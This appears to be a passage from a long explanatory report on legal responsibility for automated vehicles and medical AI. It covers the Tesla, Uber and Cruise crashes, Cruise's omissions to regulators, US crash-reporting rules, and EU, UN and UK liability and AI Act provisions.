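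The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies object to the size of the award and also argue that the verdict expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A ruling on that point could decide whether makers of Level 2 systems have to lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla's supporters have also sought help from the Florida legislature. Electrek reports that a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

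### What a warning could have changed

At 100 km/h, McGee's car covered about 28 metres a second. An alarm when the software detected the Tahoe, 52 metres away, would have given him 1.9 seconds to sit up, understand the danger and brake. An alarm for the pedestrian would have given him 1.3 seconds. Either might have made the crash less severe, but he would have needed luck to avoid it. The car could have warned him with a loud noise or a jolt of the brakes, but there would have been no time for an explanation.

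Tesla's manual describes a collision warning that monitors up to 160 metres ahead, which would have given McGee nearly 6 seconds. He said the junction was visible from at least 300 metres, or 11 seconds away. A warning that the road was about to end would therefore have been far more useful than one about the Tahoe.

In Tempe, too, a warning based on the software's assessment of danger would have come too late, because that assessment was wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact. A chime set to sound if Vasquez looked down for 3 seconds would not have depended on that assessment, and would have given her about 3 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that she needed to be braking hard about 2 seconds before impact, so she could just have braked in time.

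Both companies also had weeks or months to act on what they had recorded. Uber's managers could have watched a few minutes of video and taken Vasquez off the road. Tesla could have suspended Autopilot for McGee after his fifth or tenth strikeout and told him why while he was parked and able to read the message.

### Did the humans become a "moral crumple zone"?

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can protect an automated system and the company behind it in a similar way, by taking the blame when the system fails even though they had only limited control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly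 had to handle a situation they had rarely practised. They later received much of the blame.

The Tempe prosecution looks like a clear example. Vasquez was the only person charged, though she did not write the software that discarded Herzberg's past positions, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or remove the second operator. Uber had also given her the job of watching a machine that almost never fails, which people are known to do badly.

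But Elish's idea does not excuse Vasquez. She had a clear view and a brake pedal, and she chose to watch a show despite a rule against using her phone, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. The stronger complaint is that nobody at Uber had to defend the company's decisions in court. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons for this, since proving that one driver was negligent is much easier than tracing a death to a series of management decisions.

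The Key Largo crash fits the idea less well. McGee had more control than Vasquez because his foot was on the accelerator, and no one disputed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in its last five seconds. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault, but that did not protect Tesla. Unless its appeal succeeds, the company owes far more than its one-third share of the compensation.

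Who is held responsible depends largely on how far back a court looks. In the last few seconds before each crash, only the human could still do much to prevent it. The strongest evidence against the companies concerned earlier decisions, such as Uber's cut from two operators to one and Tesla's choice to let a driver with 22 strikeouts continue to a 23rd. A jury heard the evidence against Tesla because Angulo and the Benavides family, who wanted the public to know what the company had done, refused a confidential settlement.

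## A robotaxi company that withheld part of the story, and US crash reporting

The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case needed years and a hacker's help to find out what the car had recorded. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had the full video by the morning after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. It then briefed its regulators without mentioning the dragging. The car's mistake and the company's omission had different causes, and US agencies punished them in different ways.

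### Twelve seconds on Fifth Street

An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when the light turned green. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the accident, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid robotaxi rides in the state. The table summarizes Exponent's timeline.

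| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h (22 mph); the Cruise car, in the next lane, does not predict that she will enter its path |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | Software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | Software begins to steer and brake |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.2 | Left front wheel runs over her |
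| 1.8 | Car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 5.8 | Software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good |

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and stayed put. The Cruise car drove on for about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

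After a collision, the car's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and chose its response accordingly. It based the estimate on where it had recorded nearby objects just before impact. By then the woman was lying so low that the laser sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

A frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the outermost lane so that it would not block traffic. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map made the software classify the position as unacceptable, so the car started moving again to reach a different one.

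In Tempe, the software had kept reclassifying Herzberg. Exponent found that Cruise's software also classified the pedestrian inconsistently, but that this made no difference after the impact because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Its error was in locating her. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, yet the software never tracked her after the impact. It stopped the car because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

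Cruise had a software fix within a month. In early November it recalled all 950 of its driverless systems to install the update, which it said would have kept the car stationary.

### What each agency heard

An engineer described the dragging in an internal message at 3:45 the next morning. Cruise staff discussed it at two meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for the call with NHTSA, a company lawyer thought the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The talking points for that call included the statement that Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response.

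The plan was to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Cruise would explain the dragging if anyone asked.

| Agency | First briefing, 3 October | Full video received |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video froze or went blank; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The two sides dispute what Cruise showed; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
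| California Public Utilities Commission | Telephone call; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Video played properly; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Shown at the meeting |

The engineer presenting to NHTSA was working from home on a poor connection. He paused the video after the first impact to answer questions and did not restart it. Several people on the call recalled him and a regulator agreeing that the last thing anyone should do is move a car with a person underneath, but nobody from Cruise said that its car had done so.

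The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full video with interruptions, though one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic search of the engineer's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that the full video was played, but called the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging either way.

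At the city meeting that afternoon, once the video played without interruption, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the footage for the first time. One described the moment the car set off again as a "jolt of lightning".

But Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman, and it kept showing the clip that afternoon. Early reports had blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting them.

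### The written reports

Federal rules also required Cruise to send NHTSA a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left this task to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first report. Two lawyers and the communications director received the draft for approval. They discussed several wording changes, such as replacing "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her, but nobody mentioned the dragging.

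For the report due after ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the accident or the injured woman. One replied that there was none, referring only to her medical condition. The paralegal thought the reply also covered the accident and filed the same account again, with a note that there were no updates. Cruise's crash reports did not mention the movement until the third, filed on 3 November after GM had urged the company to include it. Cruise had described the movement in its recall report to NHTSA the day before.

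Some Cruise employees argued that the rule covered only the collision and that NHTSA had the video anyway. Neither argument is convincing, because the instructions explicitly asked for "post-crash details", and someone searching thousands of written reports for a pattern cannot find a fact that appears only in an attached video.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city's questions truthfully, which would make little sense if Cruise was trying to hide something from the DMV.

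However, two employees reported hearing that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that the regulators had missed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel accepted that there had been some relief but reasoned that this did not prove there had been a plan beforehand. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why nobody called the DMV that afternoon.

The law firm's report was also limited because the firm did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

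Ten months later, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The company admitted the offence, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The charge concerned the first written report, while most of Quinn Emanuel's analysis concerned the meetings, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other. But readers who rely on the law firm's finding of good faith should know that Cruise later accepted responsibility for a crime that requires intent.

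### Penalties for the driving and for the silence

| Body | For the driving error | For the reporting failure |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended driverless operation on 24 October 2023 because the car responded unsafely | Gave the omission as a second ground for the suspension |
| NHTSA | Opened a defect investigation; Cruise recalled its cars | $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and at least two years of closer oversight |
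| Utilities commission | None | $112,500 penalty |
| Justice Department | None | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets certain terms. Cruise had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. It had first offered the utilities commission $75,000.

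Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary. Losing the right to run driverless cars in California hurt the company far more. It paused its driverless service in every city, cut 24% of its staff and parted ways with 11 people involved in the briefings. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

No penalty fell on an individual. Britain has since created specific criminal offences for withholding safety information about automated vehicles.

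To meet its obligations, Cruise only had to pass on one fact that dozens of its staff already knew, not explain a black-box model. The car had recorded the accident in enough detail for Exponent to time it in hundredths of a second. The DMV eventually learned the withheld fact from another government agency. If Cruise had answered to a single regulator and the video shown to that regulator had frozen, the truth might have taken much longer to come out.

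### Who must report a crash, and when

Cruise broke NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds the companies that NHTSA names in an attached list. In 2026 there were 106 of these companies, including carmakers, software and equipment suppliers, and robotaxi operators. The order does not require private owners and drivers to report.

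A company must report a crash on a US public road if the crash had one of the consequences in the table and the company's system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. The 30-second window matters because a system may switch itself off just before impact, as Tesla's Autopilot did in Key Largo.

| Consequence | Automated driving system (Level 3 and above) | Level 2 system |
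|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

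The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. If it later learns something important about a serious crash, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

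The order runs until 24 April 2028. Federal agencies also need approval from the White House budget office to collect this kind of information, and in 2026 NHTSA applied to renew that approval for three years. According to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA received 14 comments, most of which supported the renewal but asked for changes. NHTSA did not change the order, so companies were still reporting under the 2025 version at the end of 2026.

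### What the 2025 amendment relaxed

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. They also had to report Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow-away and automated driving system crashes that caused any property damage. If two companies were responsible for the same car, both often had to report. NHTSA estimates that the June 2025 changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

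NHTSA's chief counsel said that companies could now "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call at weekends and led to mistakes. NHTSA agreed and added that its own follow-up often began several days later and that most companies contacted it directly after a serious crash anyway.

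The Cruise case gives some support to the first argument and very little to the last. An extra four days might have let the one employee who knew the reporting system well, who was on holiday, catch the omission. But the company already had the facts when it filed the one-day report, so haste was not the main problem. Cruise also called NHTSA directly within hours, but nobody on the call mentioned the dragging.

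I think the slower timetable for updates is the riskier change. A company that discovers on 8 October that its first report left out something important now has until 15 November to correct it, and in the meantime other cars may be running the same software.

### What the crash data can show

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems and up to 3,700 involving Level 2 systems. The agency uses these reports to spot crashes that deserve an investigation and faults that recur across a fleet. They suit this purpose well because a single account of a car moving off with someone underneath is enough reason to check whether other cars would do the same.

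The crash reports are much less useful for ranking companies by safety, because they do not include the miles each fleet has driven. Suppose one company reports 200 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million. The second has a tenth as many crashes but five times the crash rate (10 per million miles against 2). Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate, but the order does not require other companies to do so.

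Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. A robotaxi operator monitors its whole fleet and will know about even a scraped bumper. A maker of Level 2 cars may hear of a crash only if the car transmits data or the owner complains, so a carmaker that collects little data will look safer than one that collects a lot. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, which can inflate some totals. In many of the reported crashes, someone else ran into the automated car.

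Crash reports may also be incomplete. As part of its 2024 settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier filings and amended four other crash reports to add details about what its driving system had done. Those gaps were found only because a fifth case had gone badly wrong.

### May a company keep the details secret?

NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The company must bracket the exact words it wants hidden and send a separate letter justifying the claim. NHTSA still sees the full text and can reject the request. It allows no other confidentiality claims because similar facts about ordinary crashes are already public.

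These three items are among the most informative in the report. In the Cruise case, the dragging would have appeared only in the narrative. The rest of the form could have been accurate and still have described a car that hit a pedestrian and stopped.

Tesla has used the exceptions heavily. During 2025 it withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, while Waymo left most of its own readable. Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep its answers to questions about the robotaxi service's safety secret. When the Washington Post sued for crash records that the agency had withheld, Tesla argued that competitors could use software versions and crash details to work out how well each release of its system performed. Companies also worry more generally that a candid account of a crash may end up in a rival's advertising or a claimant's lawsuit. If publication led them to write as little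 as possible, the regulator would lose information too.

Safety advocates reply that these companies test and sell their systems on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. Outsiders need the narrative to tell whether a car caused a crash or was stopped at a red light when someone hit it, and they need the version number to check whether an update fixed the problem.

The companies' argument for confidentiality is stronger for the software version number than for the narrative. Rivals could learn something from a table of crashes by software release, but hardly anything from a sentence saying that a car pulled over with a person underneath. A company can protect technical details without hiding what happened. The published copy of Exponent's report redacts sensor specifications, software versions and decision thresholds, yet readers can follow the accident from start to finish.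 NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, and a claim that covers a whole narrative is far too broad to meet that instruction.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

The order applies only when a vehicle hits something or contributes to another vehicle hitting something. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may therefore do serious harm without anyone having to file a report.

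On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had obstructed ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. The letter named no companies or incidents.

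NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating Waymo cars that passed school buses that had stopped with their warning lights on, which is illegal in Texas. Much of the evidence came from cameras on Austin school buses. Since no car hit a child in these cases, the order would not have required Waymo to report them.

California has narrowed this gap a little. Until July 2026, police who stopped a driverless car for breaking a traffic law had no driver to ticket. They can now issue a notice to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV.

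### Planned rules on how the cars must drive

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things like brakes and mirrors but not how well software drives. NHTSA therefore relies heavily on crash reports and recalls to find and fix safety problems after cars are on the road, whereas the FDA looks for such problems in medical devices before they are sold.

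The government now plans to set standards for the driving itself. In a national strategy published on 3 September 2026, it promised the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. It also aims to remove regulatory barriers, expand commercial use and make it easier for automated vehicles to cross state lines.

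NHTSA intends to define a list of "behavioral competencies" and a repeatable test for each. Morrison told Bloomberg that he wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a car passes (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). The article also describes cases that such tests might cover, including Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed, which prompted a recall of thousands of vehicles.

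A published test would give the public a common measure that, unlike crash reports, does not depend on mileage or on a company's candour. But no one at Cruise had foreseen a pedestrian being thrown under the car from the next lane, and the people writing a standard might not have either. Reports of real accidents will still be needed to show which tests are missing.

The Office of Management and Budget scheduled the first step of this work, a request for public comment, for October 2026, and Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing older requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the rule that driverless vehicles must have a brake pedal, which would help Tesla sell its Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without manual controls.

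The planned rule would also replace what the government calls a "patchwork" of state laws with a uniform approach. Companies have good reason to want one set of tests. But a state agency ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road in October 2023, three weeks after the accident and a year before the federal penalties. If uniform federal rules displaced state permits, NHTSA would need a similar power to act quickly when a company leaves out information.

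## How European and British law decide who must explain and who must pay

Unlike the United States, the European Union requires a public authority to approve each new car model before anyone can sell it. An independent assessor must also certify most software that guides treatment. The EU and Britain have rewritten the rules on who is legally responsible for an injury.

Two imagined products, both sold in 2029, help show how these laws fit together. The first is a sepsis alarm that a company trained on hospital records and sold to an EU hospital. It gives no alert for a woman with sepsis, and she loses a foot. The second is a Level 3 car, on sale in the EU and Britain, that can drive itself on motorways. While driving itself, it hits a broken-down van and injures the man standing beside it.

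### What the AI Act requires of the sepsis alarm

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and divides those duties between the provider (here, the company that sells the alarm) and the deployer (the hospital). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the alarm is high-risk. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review.

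The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the official list of what the provider must tell the hospital in the instructions for use. It includes:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy the hospital can expect, how the provider measured it and what might lower it
- known circumstances that may endanger health
- performance for particular groups of patients, "when appropriate"
- details of the training and test data, also "when appropriate"
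- the measures for human oversight
- how to collect and read the system's logs

The model card that the United States has just repealed included much of the same information. But a US vendor could lawfully write "not available" beside external validation, whereas the EU text requires information that is "complete, correct and clear". A provider that breaks this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

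Article 13 may share one weakness of the model card. A provider in Epic's position could argue that its use of billing codes to identify sepsis was not an "appropriate" detail to include, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether it was.

The Act does not plainly require an explanation of each output, either. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore sell a black-box alarm with good test results and clear advice on what a score means, if it satisfied an assessor that staff can use the scores properly.

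### Being aware of automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the alarm so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias, which they must be able to "remain aware" of.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. A provider can print a warning about over-reliance in the manual and argue that it has complied, even if nurses keep following the alarm. Awareness is also hard to prove or disprove, so an authority would struggle to enforce the rule.

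They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The duty falls mainly on the provider, but over-reliance also depends on the setting. A nurse with twelve patients rather than four may not have time to question an alert, and the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has. The Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this doesn't guarantee them enough time for it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would at least give assessors something to test against.

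Article 14 would have done little for the woman who lost her foot. The power to disregard or reverse an output would not have helped her, because the alarm never went off. Her best protection was the part about limits, because if the ward knew that the alarm missed many cases, the nurse had a reason to keep looking for sepsis herself.

### Can the patient demand an explanation?

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the patient in this example probably can't use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That annex lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I, so the right doesn't cover a device that appears only there.

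Some hospital software is in both lists. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. Suppose the company also sells a version that ranks emergency department patients by urgency. If the hospital left a man waiting for six hours because the software ranked him low, he could ask for an explanation, provided the decision significantly affected him in a way he considers harmful to his health.

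The hospital, not the software company, would have to explain to the patient the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. An explanation such as "The software ranked you as low priority because your pulse and temperature were normal, and the nurse accepted the ranking" might be enough. He has no right to the model's weights or its error rate, so he might still not learn how often the system ranks sick people too low.

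People can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, reads Article 86 of the AI Act as a fallback for cases where the GDPR gives no such right. The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement, so a doctor's involvement would normally exclude it. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a patient might have a stronger claim to an explanation at a hospital where staff follow the software almost without thinking.

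### Dates that moved and a revision that may move them again

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the triage tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the sepsis alarm.

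The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of technical standards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, insisted on fixed dates. The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it is hard to see how this right can work before the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk take effect in December 2027.

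If the company lawfully sells one unit of its alarm before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, according to Cuatrecasas. A hospital buying the alarm in 2029 should therefore ask when the company designed it. The rule gives providers some reason to avoid changing an old model, which is a problem for software that loses accuracy as patients and treatments change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this may cover tools sold to public hospitals.

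Device makers had hoped to leave the high-risk regime altogether, but *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a reaction from their European association, MedTech Europe, confirms that they failed. The association had argued for a single route to compliance through device law. Parliament had proposed this for all regulated products, but the final text allows it only for machinery.

Medical devices got a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects patients at least as well as the AI Act, and providers may then skip the duplicate requirement. The Commission may limit the articles on information and oversight, among others, but it may not lower the overall level of protection.

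A separate revision of device law could go further. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to the part of Annex I where the AI Act applies only to a limited extent. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that several governments support the idea, while some want to add to the Commission's powers to set AI requirements within device law. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal when it voted on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

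The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but its concern about the exemption is reasonable, because Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind the sepsis alarm directly and patients would depend on the Commission to write equivalent requirements into device law. Parliament aims to adopt its position early in 2027 and must then agree a text with the Council, so a company planning a product for 2029 cannot yet know which rules will govern it.

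### Why most of the AI Act does not apply to the car

Cars are already in the part of Annex I where device makers want their products listed. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in that part, and they don't include the rules on instructions and human oversight. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has instead had to take those rules into account when it writes vehicle legislation about AI safety components. This duty binds the Commission, so a driver or an injured pedestrian cannot rely on it before that legislation is in place.

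Vehicle law works through type approval. The manufacturer submits a vehicle model to a national authority, which checks it against EU and United Nations technical rules. Approval from one EU country is valid throughout the EU.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, set the first international requirements for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads at speeds up to 130 km/h, raised from an initial 60 km/h. It also specifies when the car must prompt the driver to take over.

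Every such car must carry a device that logs when the automated driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The device also logs how the driver overrode the system or why the system switched itself off. After the crash with the van, the log would show that the system was driving and whether it had prompted the driver to take over. The log would also show if the system had disengaged a second before impact, so the manufacturer could not use the disengagement to conceal that the system had been driving.

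The recorder is much less useful for finding out why a car failed to stop. The regulation does not require it to store camera footage or how the software classified each object. In Tempe, such a log would have shown that Uber's system was on and that the car struck something, but not how the software had classified Elaine Herzberg. New EU cars also carry an event data recorder, which stores speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. EU law makes this data available to national authorities for accident research but does not give victims a right to it.

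### A safety case for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. The UN is preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems in general. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after adoption, so this one cannot bind manufacturers before 2027. A parallel version is meant for countries such as the United States that don't use type approval.

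Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. The manufacturer might claim, for example, that the car never moves off after a collision while a person could be underneath. It would support this claim with simulations, track tests and an analysis of how the sensors might lose track of someone. An assessor could challenge the weakest step, for example by asking what happens if the person is lying too low for the laser sensors to detect.

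Such questioning might have exposed how much Cruise's software depended on distinguishing a side impact from a frontal one. But assessors will not think of every accident, so the draft's requirements continue after approval. The authority audits how the company manages safety, and the company must monitor its cars in use and report serious events. A 2022 EU regulation already imposes similar duties for fully driverless vehicles.

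A safety case suits a black-box model well because the manufacturer has to show how the whole car behaves but does not have to explain each of the model's outputs. However, the manufacturer presents the safety case to the approval authority, and an injured person would normally see it only if a court ordered the manufacturer to disclose it.

### Making it easier to prove a defect

EU courts will soon have clearer powers to give that order. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which each member state must write into its own law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

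Under both directives, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a machine learning model, this could mean hiring experts to examine software that the manufacturer refuses to show them.

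The 2024 directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it is built into a car or delivered over the internet. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

Claimants get help with evidence as well. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the material in an understandable form. The court must also presume certain facts:

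| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
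| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For the last one, the directive's preamble lists machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity. It also states that claimants can show that proof is difficult without having to explain how an AI system works.

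### The patient and the van driver go to court

Suppose the instructions state that the alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases. It will then miss one in five even when it works as described, so the patient's case alone doesn't prove a defect. She asks for the alarm's results across the hospital, which show that it caught only 40 of 120 cases, or 33%. That makes a defect likely. The company can still dispute causation by arguing that doctors suspected sepsis anyway, or that earlier antibiotics would not have saved her foot.

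The accuracy statement required by Article 13 therefore becomes evidence in a claim for damages. A company that promises 80% rather than 35% will sell more alarms, but it also raises the level of safety people may expect. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue. The best evidence may be gone by then unless medical records law or the hospital's own policy requires the logs to be kept longer.

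The man beside the van has an easier case. Driving into a large stationary object on a clear day looks like an obvious malfunction, and the recorder shows that the system was driving. If the company withholds its camera data, the court must presume a defect.

Such a rule would have helped the Key Largo plaintiffs, but only partly. Tesla said it did not have the collision snapshot, and a court cannot easily penalise a company for withholding something that appears not to exist. The plaintiffs might still have needed a hacker to show that the snapshot existed.

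The EU directive would more clearly have changed Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as the driver's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Tesla would have owed all of the compensation, not just its one-third share, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the actual award.

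Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. It matters for machine learning because a developer may argue that nobody could have predicted a strange error. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, and testing an alarm on a hospital's old records can reveal a good deal about it before staff start to use it.

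National negligence law, not the directive, governs claims against a doctor who ignores a correct alert or a hospital that sets a poorly chosen threshold. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Britain names the responsible company in advance

The new directive does not apply in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs defective products. It is uncertain whether that Act covers standalone software. For automated cars, Parliament took a different approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which establishes before any crash who is responsible for the driving.

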